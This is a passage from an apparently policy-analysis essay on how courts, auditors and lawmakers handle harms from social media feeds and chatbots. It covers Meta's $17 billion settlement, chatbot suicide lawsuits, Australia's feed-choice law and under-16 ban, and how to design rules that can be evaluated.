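*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the other main terms. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and check ages more carefully. It must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized. A court order forbids it from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

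The condition about rivals addresses a problem that an audit of one company can't solve. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in restricting its competitors, but the experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports the point, since adults who quit Instagram spent that time on other apps.

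Some critics think the terms of Meta's settlement do not fix the main problem. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, says that few teenagers will choose the non-personalized feed because few people change their default settings. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher, who notes that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects to the required age checks because she expects them to make Meta collect more data about all its users.

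### Approval and later cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours. She had to decide whether it was fair, reasonable and lawful, not whether Instagram had harmed anyone. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first pressed the lawyers on the deal's details and raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. The first payment was due by September 26, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Texas reached a separate agreement, bringing the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

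The settlement did not end claims by individuals and school districts. Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (2026) reports that the two companies were back in court in late October over claims that features like endless scrolling had hooked young users and damaged their mental health. Meta then settled with the two plaintiffs and avoided a November trial, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*.

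### The settlement's own auditor

The states also required an independent auditor to check whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. This is an improvement on the Digital Services Act, which lets a platform choose its own auditor.

Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, interview staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. Meta can still withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states can ask the courts to enforce the terms, but teenagers and their parents gain no new right to do so.

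Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, welcomed the outside check but noted that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST. Audit reports under the Digital Services Act are more open. The auditor's work may also end too soon. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that work will last five years, while most of Meta's duties last ten.

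The auditor should be able to check many of these duties easily. For example, Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meeting this target doesn't show that the responses were right, or that the teenagers who sent the reports were any safer.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will also assess how well the new features work, which is much harder. Suppose the daily limit cuts teenagers' average time on Instagram from 150 minutes to 110, but they spend 30 of those 40 minutes on other apps. Meta's records would show a 40-minute drop, although their total time on apps fell by only 10 minutes. Even an accurate total wouldn't show whether the teenagers slept better or felt happier.

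To learn that, the auditor would need a comparison group, and there is none when a limit reaches nearly every American teenager at once. Teenagers whose parents lift the limit would be a poor substitute, since their families probably differ in other ways. Meta could instead introduce the limit in some areas a few months before others, in random order, and survey teenagers in both. If its rivals accept similar duties, the change from two hours to one would be another chance to do this. Meta has also promised to set up a research foundation and give it data from users who consent. That could help researchers study wellbeing, though those users may not be typical.

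### Chatbots and self-harm

Families have brought similar lawsuits over chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

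The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with him, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits that month, four of them over suicides.

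Lawsuits over chatbots have better evidence than most lawsuits over social media feeds, because a jury can read what the chatbot said. An auditor could also send similar messages to the chatbot and count the dangerous replies. A bad reply to a suicidal teenager may well be enough to show that a company failed to take reasonable care.

It is difficult to prove that a conversation with a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among so many people at risk, some would die even if every reply were perfect. To establish general causation, researchers would have to show that some kinds of replies raise the risk of suicide, but they can't ethically assign suicidal people to receive those replies. To establish specific causation, a family has to show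 that the replies contributed to their relative's death. A transcript is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Letting people define their own harm

An auditor usually decides which harm to look for before meeting anyone who has suffered it. Metcalf and colleagues want people who live with algorithmic systems to have more say, and see the courts as one way to get it. Accountability usually involves a company that has to explain itself and a regulator that can judge the explanation. Metcalf and colleagues add the public, who should be able to challenge both the regulator's judgment and the company's conduct.

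A lawsuit can include complaints that a standard test leaves out. A teenager can tell a jury that she couldn't stop scrolling, even if no auditor has a threshold for compulsive use. Metcalf and colleagues also describe how ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands sued Uber and its competitor Ola for data about their pay, work assignments and suspensions. The drivers won, partly because European data protection law gave them a right to meaningful information about automated decisions.

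But they are much less hopeful about American courts, which they call "the primary route—and the primary roadblock" for people seeking redress. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Fear of future harm usually isn't enough. Judges will hear a claim only if it fits a category the law already recognizes.

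*Newman v. Google* shows how hard it can be to prove that an algorithmic system discriminates. Black video creators said that YouTube had restricted their videos because of their race, which cut their audience and income. The court found no evidence of intentional discrimination. It also rejected their free speech claim because YouTube isn't part of the government. The creators could describe what had happened to their videos but had little information about how YouTube made its decisions.

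Metcalf and colleagues propose that companies publish impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's likely effects, and that the public be able to challenge them in court. Environmental law already works roughly this way. Opponents of a project can argue that its assessment ignored an important effect or used a poor method, and judges often decide such cases on whether the assessors followed proper procedures. A court could therefore order a platform to study teenagers' sleep without first deciding how much sleep they had lost. This is a sensible way around the problem of proof, but a company could produce a thorough assessment and then change nothing.

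### Delay, secrecy and missing plaintiffs

Lawsuits are slow. Nearly three years passed between the states' complaint against Meta and their settlement. A girl who was 15 when the states sued was about 18 when they settled, so she was nearly too old for the new limits to apply to her.

Lawsuits are expensive, and individuals usually depend on lawyers who take a share of any winnings and therefore have good reason to choose people with severe injuries and detailed records. Someone who has lost half an hour of sleep a night has no claim worth the cost of suing, even if ten million others have lost the same amount. A class action can combine small claims, but its members must still have similar enough injuries, and Metcalf and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to add up harms that are only probable for each person.

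Settlements also keep evidence out of public view. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that she would have preferred the Oakland trial to continue so people could hear more about what Meta knew. The settlement came before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. The states may still have been right to settle, since a verdict could have taken months and an appeal years, and without a settlement there might never have been an auditor. Swift (2026) reports that New Mexico could not get comparable enforcement terms in its court order against Meta.

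Discovery can discourage companies from doing the kind of research it exposes. If a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knows about, its lawyers may prefer that nobody investigates. Metcalf and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, and note that researchers worried the reaction to Haugen's disclosures would discourage research on social media. A legal duty to study the product would reduce the incentive to avoid research, because a company could then also be liable for failing to investigate.

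Courts deal worst with harms that have many causes or no particular victim. If public trust in elections falls, nobody has the particular injury required for standing to sue, because everyone shares the harm. If ten employers' systems all reject the same applicant, she is seriously harmed, but each employer can truthfully say that she was free to apply elsewhere.

A 1980 California Supreme Court decision is a partial precedent for dividing responsibility. The plaintiffs were women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. A court might similarly divide responsibility among social media companies by how long a teenager had used each app. But feeds differ from one another and depression is common, whereas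 the DES manufacturers all sold essentially the same drug and it caused an unusual cancer.

### Paying for unproven effects

A company can also pay for harm it did not cause. Jurors hear from one badly injured person, not from the people the product helped, and they judge the company's past decisions knowing the outcome. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns supporters of the March verdicts to consider what they are cheering for. One reason for caution is that design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling keeps people on an app only if they like what it shows them, so penalizing the design can become penalizing the company for publishing what people want to see.

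The size of a settlement doesn't show how much harm a company did. According to Jackson, the states at first sought much more than they got. If, for illustration, they had asked for $200 billion and Meta thought it had a 10 percent chance of having to pay the full amount, its expected loss would have been $20 billion. Paying $17.1 billion over ten years would then have been cheaper on average than continuing, even if all of Meta's arguments about teenagers' mental health were correct. The same settlement could also have been a bargain for a company that had done far more than $17.1 billion in damage, since that is only about three months of Meta's profit.

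## Rules that do not wait for measured harm

Courts usually act after someone gets hurt, but a legislature can restrict a product before anyone has measured what it does. Governments already do this with cars, toys and medicines. Some now do it with algorithmic systems, using measures that range from requiring a company to write down the risks it foresees to banning a product. All of these measures burden someone before the evidence is complete, so lawmakers need a way to decide when to act.

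### Weighing a harm that nobody has measured

A simple rule is to act if the probability of harm, p, times its size, H, exceeds the cost of acting, C:

pH > C.

Suppose a feature has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and removing it would do 5 units of harm to users and the company. The expected harm of keeping it is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, so a government should remove it even though it is probably harmless.

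This assumes that the rule prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, the condition becomes epH > C. A rule that prevents 40 percent of the harm has an expected benefit of 4, which doesn't justify a cost of 5.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows H for slow or widely shared harms. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 can get an expected harm of 10 by guessing that H is 10,000. If they guess 10 million, a chance of one in a million gives the same result. Opponents of a rule can inflate C in the same way by imagining all the inventions the rule might prevent. It is more honest to calculate the break-even value of H, which is C/p, or 50 in the first example, and then argue about whether the harm could plausibly be that large.

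The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) officially estimates that the Australian government's planned online safety law will cost Australian businesses A$1.408 million a year, but it describes the benefits only in words. That is about 5 cents per Australian, so almost any benefit would justify the cost to businesses. The estimate includes expenses such as legal advice and new internal systems, but leaves out whatever users might lose, which is what many of the law's critics worry about.

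### Permanent harms and temporary rules

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the harm will stop once somebody acts. It makes less sense if the harm is permanent.

Suppose the feature still has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If harmful, it does 10 units of harm a year for ten years, and a rule against it causes a loss of 0.5 units a year. A study will show after one year whether the feature is harmful. The table shows the expected total loss under three policies. In the second row, one year of exposure is enough to cause all 100 units of harm.

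| | Wait for the study | Adopt a permanent rule now | Adopt a rule now and lift it if the study finds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops when the feature goes | 1.45 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Harm is permanent after one year | 10 | 5 | 0.95 |

Waiting costs much less than a permanent rule if the harm is reversible, but twice as much if the harm is permanent. The temporary rule costs the least in both cases because the government pays for the remaining nine years only if the feature proves harmful.

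The example favors temporary rules, since few studies of slow harms could give a clear answer in a year. The effects of some rules are also hard to undo. If a law makes companies check everyone's age, repealing it won't recover identity documents that have already leaked. But governments do sometimes reverse their rules, as New Orleans did when it banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and then, in July 2022, allowed it again for investigating violent crimes.

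### What impact assessments record

The mildest measure requires an impact assessment before a company or agency deploys a system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues examine how such assessments work in other fields. They distinguish harms, which particular people suffer, from impacts, the standardized quantities that assessors agree to record in place of those harms.

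An environmental assessment estimates how much a project will pollute a river compared with what would happen without it. It does not directly measure the harms that may follow, such as people nearby getting sick, losing crops or giving up swimming in the river. Connecting the impact to these harms takes several kinds of expert. A chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a doctor can say what it does to the body, and a psychologist may know how exposure affects children's learning.

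For a social media feed, most of the later steps in that chain are missing. A platform might choose to record how often people see posts that break its rules on eating disorders. If that number fell by half, the assessment would show a clear improvement, even if a girl were watching 300 dieting videos a week, because the number doesn't count videos that the rules permit.

Metcalf and colleagues add that an assessment makes nobody accountable if the company decides which findings to act on, as often happens with human rights assessments. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), their longer report for the research institute Data & Society, lists ten things an assessment system must specify, including who can read the results, whom the assessors must consult and how people can get redress.

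Assessments are cheap, so even a small chance of preventing harm can justify them. But they may prevent almost no harm if the company can file the document and carry on as before.

### Feed choices and addictive features

A stronger approach is to regulate a product's design, as Australia's Parliament did on November 25, 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. The law requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of harm, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The duty covers foreseeable risks of serious harm, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for an injury.

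The best-known part of the plan is the choice of feed. Albanese and Wells explain in *My feed, My Way* that platforms will have to ask new and existing users whether their default feed should include personalized recommendations or only the accounts they follow. Secomb reports in *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned* that the government calls this a "neutral choice", neither opt-in nor opt-out. Campaigners had wanted a stronger rule that made a chronological feed the default for everyone.

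A lasting default is a stronger measure than a tab, because an app can offer a good "Following" tab and still return users to recommendations every time they open it. European law already gives users an alternative to personalized feeds but doesn't require platforms to prompt them about it, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

Much depends on rules the government hasn't finished writing. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that users' choice of feed determines whose posts appear, but not their order. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could still put the angriest posts from followed accounts at the top.

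The X experiment suggests that the choice will matter most for new users, who haven't yet followed accounts that an algorithm showed them.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to half on a chronological feed and that users become much less satisfied. He also said such feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) replies that less time on the platform is what the law's supporters want. She accepts the point about brands but says they learned to post so often because Instagram rewarded it.

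Her first reply is good, but it doesn't address the drop in satisfaction, which is a real drawback if people simply see fewer posts they care about. The 2020 election experiment also partly supports Mosseri, because people who were switched to chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content. But satisfaction is an imperfect guide to wellbeing. In the French chatbot trial, people rated their conversations as pleasant but became lonelier. The Australian plan sensibly responds to this disagreement by letting people who prefer recommendations keep them.

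The government has proposed going further for users under 18 by requiring services to protect them from addictive features and features that can damage their self-esteem. Meta accepted some restrictions of this kind in its settlement with the American states.

The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act in a similar way. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded adults with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards. The Commission did not have to show that the points had made anyone addicted. TikTok withdrew the rewards within months and promised not to bring them back in the EU. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that features of TikTok's main app, such as endless scrolling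 and autoplay, broke the same law.

Rules about named features are easy to check, but a company can replace a banned feature with a new one that works just as well. A general duty to avoid addictive design is harder to evade, but it brings back the problem of deciding what counts as addictive.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law does not punish children or their parents. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the ban and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The table combines results for children aged 10 to 15 from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and eSafety's recorded summary of the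 findings.

| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Uses a restricted platform, with or without an account | About 86% | About 81% |
| Uses social media at least daily | About 61% | About 58% |
| Says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Says children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

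The ban removed only about a fifth of account holders. Most children still used the platforms, and few had needed clever tricks to do so. Among those who kept an account, half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18 percent said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. The main failure so far seems to be the companies' checks. In *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, Howell (2026) had already concluded from the regulator's first compliance report that progress was remarkably modest.

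Children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 percent said the ban hadn't affected them. This is very weak evidence about whether social media harms teenagers, for the same reason that the trials in which few people kept to their limits were. If giving up social media improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, but the share of users falls by only 5 percentage points, average wellbeing improves by 0.01 standard deviations. A survey of about 1,000 parents and children is far too small to detect that.

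The results are more informative about side effects. Children used messaging apps and online games more often. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent. Some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked, or children may have become more secretive. If parents are less likely to notice when something goes wrong, a weakly enforced ban could leave some children worse off.

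A main argument for banning children from social media is that a ban takes everybody off at once, which experiments on individuals can't test. Australia hasn't tested it yet either, because about four in five children were still using the platforms. But fewer of them now think that everyone else is using them, and that change may turn out to be more important than the fall in the number of accounts.

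In another, more favorable survey announced by the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), most Australian parents and children reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some accounts. People's opinions about what a ban did for them are weak evidence of its effects, for the same reason that Meta's internal survey of teenage girls was. It is also hard to see how a ban could have helped most children when half of them still had accounts.

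The government has changed its definition of the platforms covered by the ban. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* lists features such as recommendation algorithms, endless feeds, displayed likes and disappearing stories. If companies can escape the ban by dropping those features, some may design a service for children without them, which might help children more than a ban they can easily get around.

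### Banned and abandoned systems

A government can also ban a particular use of a technology for everyone. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices, including building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, and using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce these bans, a regulator has to show that a company used a banned practice, but not that it hurt anyone.

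Most abandoned systems are dropped without a new law. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems in areas such as policing, hiring, welfare and education. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place, usually by their own choice. The researchers picked well-documented cases from different fields, so this doesn't show that 60 percent of all campaigns succeed.

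Publicity often mattered more than measurement. Oregon's child-welfare agency decided to drop a screening algorithm two weeks after the Associated Press reported on a similar tool, although the agency's own project had been running for four years. Cases that went through courts or regulators took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement.

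Some legal bans were based on rights rather than measured harm. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using software that predicted benefits fraud because the software violated the right to privacy. Birhane and colleagues expect that similar arguments will be needed against gradual harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance. Other bans do depend on evidence of harm. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

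Abandoning a system rarely helps the people it has already hurt. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organization did not revisit its past decisions. Employers didn't rescreen rejected résumés, for example. British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. An employer that drops its software years later can't give back the jobs applicants missed, which is another reason not to wait too long for proof.

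### Do audits crowd out stronger rules?

The AI Now Institute argues that audits, impact assessments and data access are displacing clear prohibitions and other structural remedies. All three require a company to follow a procedure but not to change its business model, so a large company can absorb the expense. AI Now points out that industry prefers them. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce supported voluntary standards and called it "premature to get into prescriptive regulation."

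AI Now's criticism of broad audits does not extend to investigations in which a regulator checks for a specific violation. One of its examples is the Australian competition regulator's case against Trivago, a hotel-comparison site. The site claimed to help people find cheap rooms, but its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it. The regulator could show that this was misleading without estimating the algorithm's effect on society.

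AI Now's 2023 argument is right about what companies prefer, but the evidence that audits prevent stronger rules is mixed. Since then, the EU has banned some uses of AI while requiring audits of the largest platforms, and Australia has adopted an age ban and a duty of care. Johnson and colleagues found that large outside audits were highly effective at persuading organizations to abandon systems, citing *Gender Shades* as an example. Audits that a company pays for seem more likely to displace other measures, because the company can claim that somebody has already checked.

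Competition law is the other structural remedy that AI Now thinks gets too little attention in these debates. A regulator could block a merger, or make platforms let users take their contacts to a rival, without proving that a feed makes anyone depressed. Having more vendors of hiring software might also reduce the number of job applicants whom every employer rejects, if the vendors' systems made different mistakes.

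But competition cases also require evidence, and the US government has struggled to supply it. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly in social networking, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time. More competition could even increase the harm, because companies that compete for attention have an incentive to make their feeds harder to stop using.

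### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules think supporters underestimate the drawbacks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, argued in a 2019 report on AI that restricting a technology because of speculative harms delays its benefits. People notice those a product hurts but not those a product that never appeared would have helped.

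Jeff Hancock, whose Stanford laboratory works on the Australian evaluation, describes teenagers who use social media to keep up with a dance team, run a small business or stay in touch with a grandmother. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, adds that there is no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. That doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority, but a ban takes these benefits away from everyone. Prompts about feeds avoid much of this loss because people can decline them.

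Free-expression objections apply most strongly to broad duties backed by large fines. The US ambassador to Australia warned that the country's new law would "push platforms to censor lawful speech", and the opposition leader promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The Australian government's own analysis also acknowledged that services might moderate content more strictly than intended.

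Large fines can lead a company to ban posts that are probably legal. The maximum fine for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of A$100 billion could owe up to A$5 billion. If it thinks that allowing a certain kind of post carries a 1 percent chance of the full fine, the expected cost is A$50 million. It would then ban those posts if they earned it only A$20 million a year. Courts will usually set lower fines, but the company still bears all the risk of leaving the posts up and little of the harm from removing them.

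This is a good reason to write narrow rules, but not to avoid regulating altogether. A limit on autoplay doesn't require a company to judge what anyone says, whereas it would have to make many such judgments under a duty to prevent content that causes "serious mental health distress", one of the government's stated aims for under-18s. Age checks fall in between because they can discourage adults from reading or posting anonymously.

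If lawmakers wait for proof of a harm that outsiders can't measure, a company benefits from keeping its data to itself. A fairer arrangement would put more of the burden of proof on whoever controls the data. For instance, lawmakers could require a platform to test a risky new feature on a small random group and publish the results before giving it to every teenager.

### Writing a rule that researchers can study

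A government can learn much more from a rule if it plans the study before the rule takes effect. The simplest design is to introduce the rule in stages, in random order.

Suppose Australia showed its feed prompt to a random half of users six months before the other half. Say that 20 percent of the first group chose the following-only feed, compared with 5 percent of the second, who had to find the setting themselves. If average wellbeing was 0.009 standard deviations higher in the first group, the effect on people who switched because of the prompt would be

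0.009/(0.20 − 0.05) = 0.06 standard deviations.

Dividing the average difference between the groups by the extra share who switched avoids comparing people who chose different feeds, since they probably differ in other ways too. This works as long as the prompt affects wellbeing only by changing people's feeds. Detecting an average difference of 0.009 would take about 200,000 people per group, which is realistic for a national rollout if the platforms help to run a short survey.

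This design would miss effects that spread between friends. A government could measure some of those effects by introducing a rule region by region, or an age limit one school year group at a time. If it stopped one year group from opening accounts and let the year above keep theirs, most of the younger pupils' close friends would be without accounts too. Researchers could then compare the two groups when each reached 14.

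Australia instead applied its ban to the whole country on one day, so eSafety has no untreated group of the same age. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, who are free to have accounts, but the two groups share classrooms and friends. The evaluation's strengths are that it will follow families for two years, use phone-tracking data as well as surveys, and link some results to administrative records. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the researchers also registered their plans publicly, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

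Its baseline is weaker. The first survey took place in the last weeks before the ban, after a national advertising campaign had begun, so some families may already have changed their habits. A single survey also can't show a trend. If teenagers' wellbeing had been falling by 0.02 standard deviations a year and the ban stopped the fall, a before-and-after comparison would show no change and miss the ban's effect. Surveys from several earlier years would show the decline.

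An expiry date would force lawmakers to look at the results. The Australian ban must have an independent review within two years, but it continues whatever the review finds. If a law expires unless Parliament renews it, its supporters have to make the case again with better evidence. The deadline has to allow time for slow effects to appear, though, and two years may be too short. A company that expects a rule to lapse may also do as little as possible until then.

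Lawmakers could also define success in advance, starting with whether the rule changed what people use. For the under-16 ban, Parliament might wait to judge the effect on wellbeing until fewer than 10 percent of children have accounts. If platforms miss that target, reviewers should examine why the platforms failed to enforce the ban before concluding that it did nothing for children's health.
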